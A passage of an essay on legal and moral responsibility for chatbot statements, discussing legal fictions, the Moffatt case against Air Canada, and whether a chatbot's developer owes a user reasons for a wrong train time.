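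The law can also treat something as true for legal purposes when everyone knows it isn't. Ludwig mentions that some jurisdictions issue an adopted child a new birth certificate naming the adoptive parents as the birth parents, which gives the family the right legal relationships. A tribunal could similarly treat a chatbot's output as the airline's statement because customers need protection, whether or not the airline asserted it. In *Moffatt*, the legal treatment matches the philosophical description fairly well, since Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its own fares. The match would be weaker if a court held a developer liable for a general-purpose chatbot's remark about a stranger's train.

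*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot settle who is answerable to the people the chatbots talk to. This seems too pessimistic for a railway's own chatbot. The traveller can show the railway her conversation, and the railway owes her the same explanation as if a clerk had given her the wrong time. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot. The developer may owe her a product that makes fewer mistakes, and a court may order the developer to pay for her taxi, but the developer has never owed her a reason for thinking that the last train left at 23:40.
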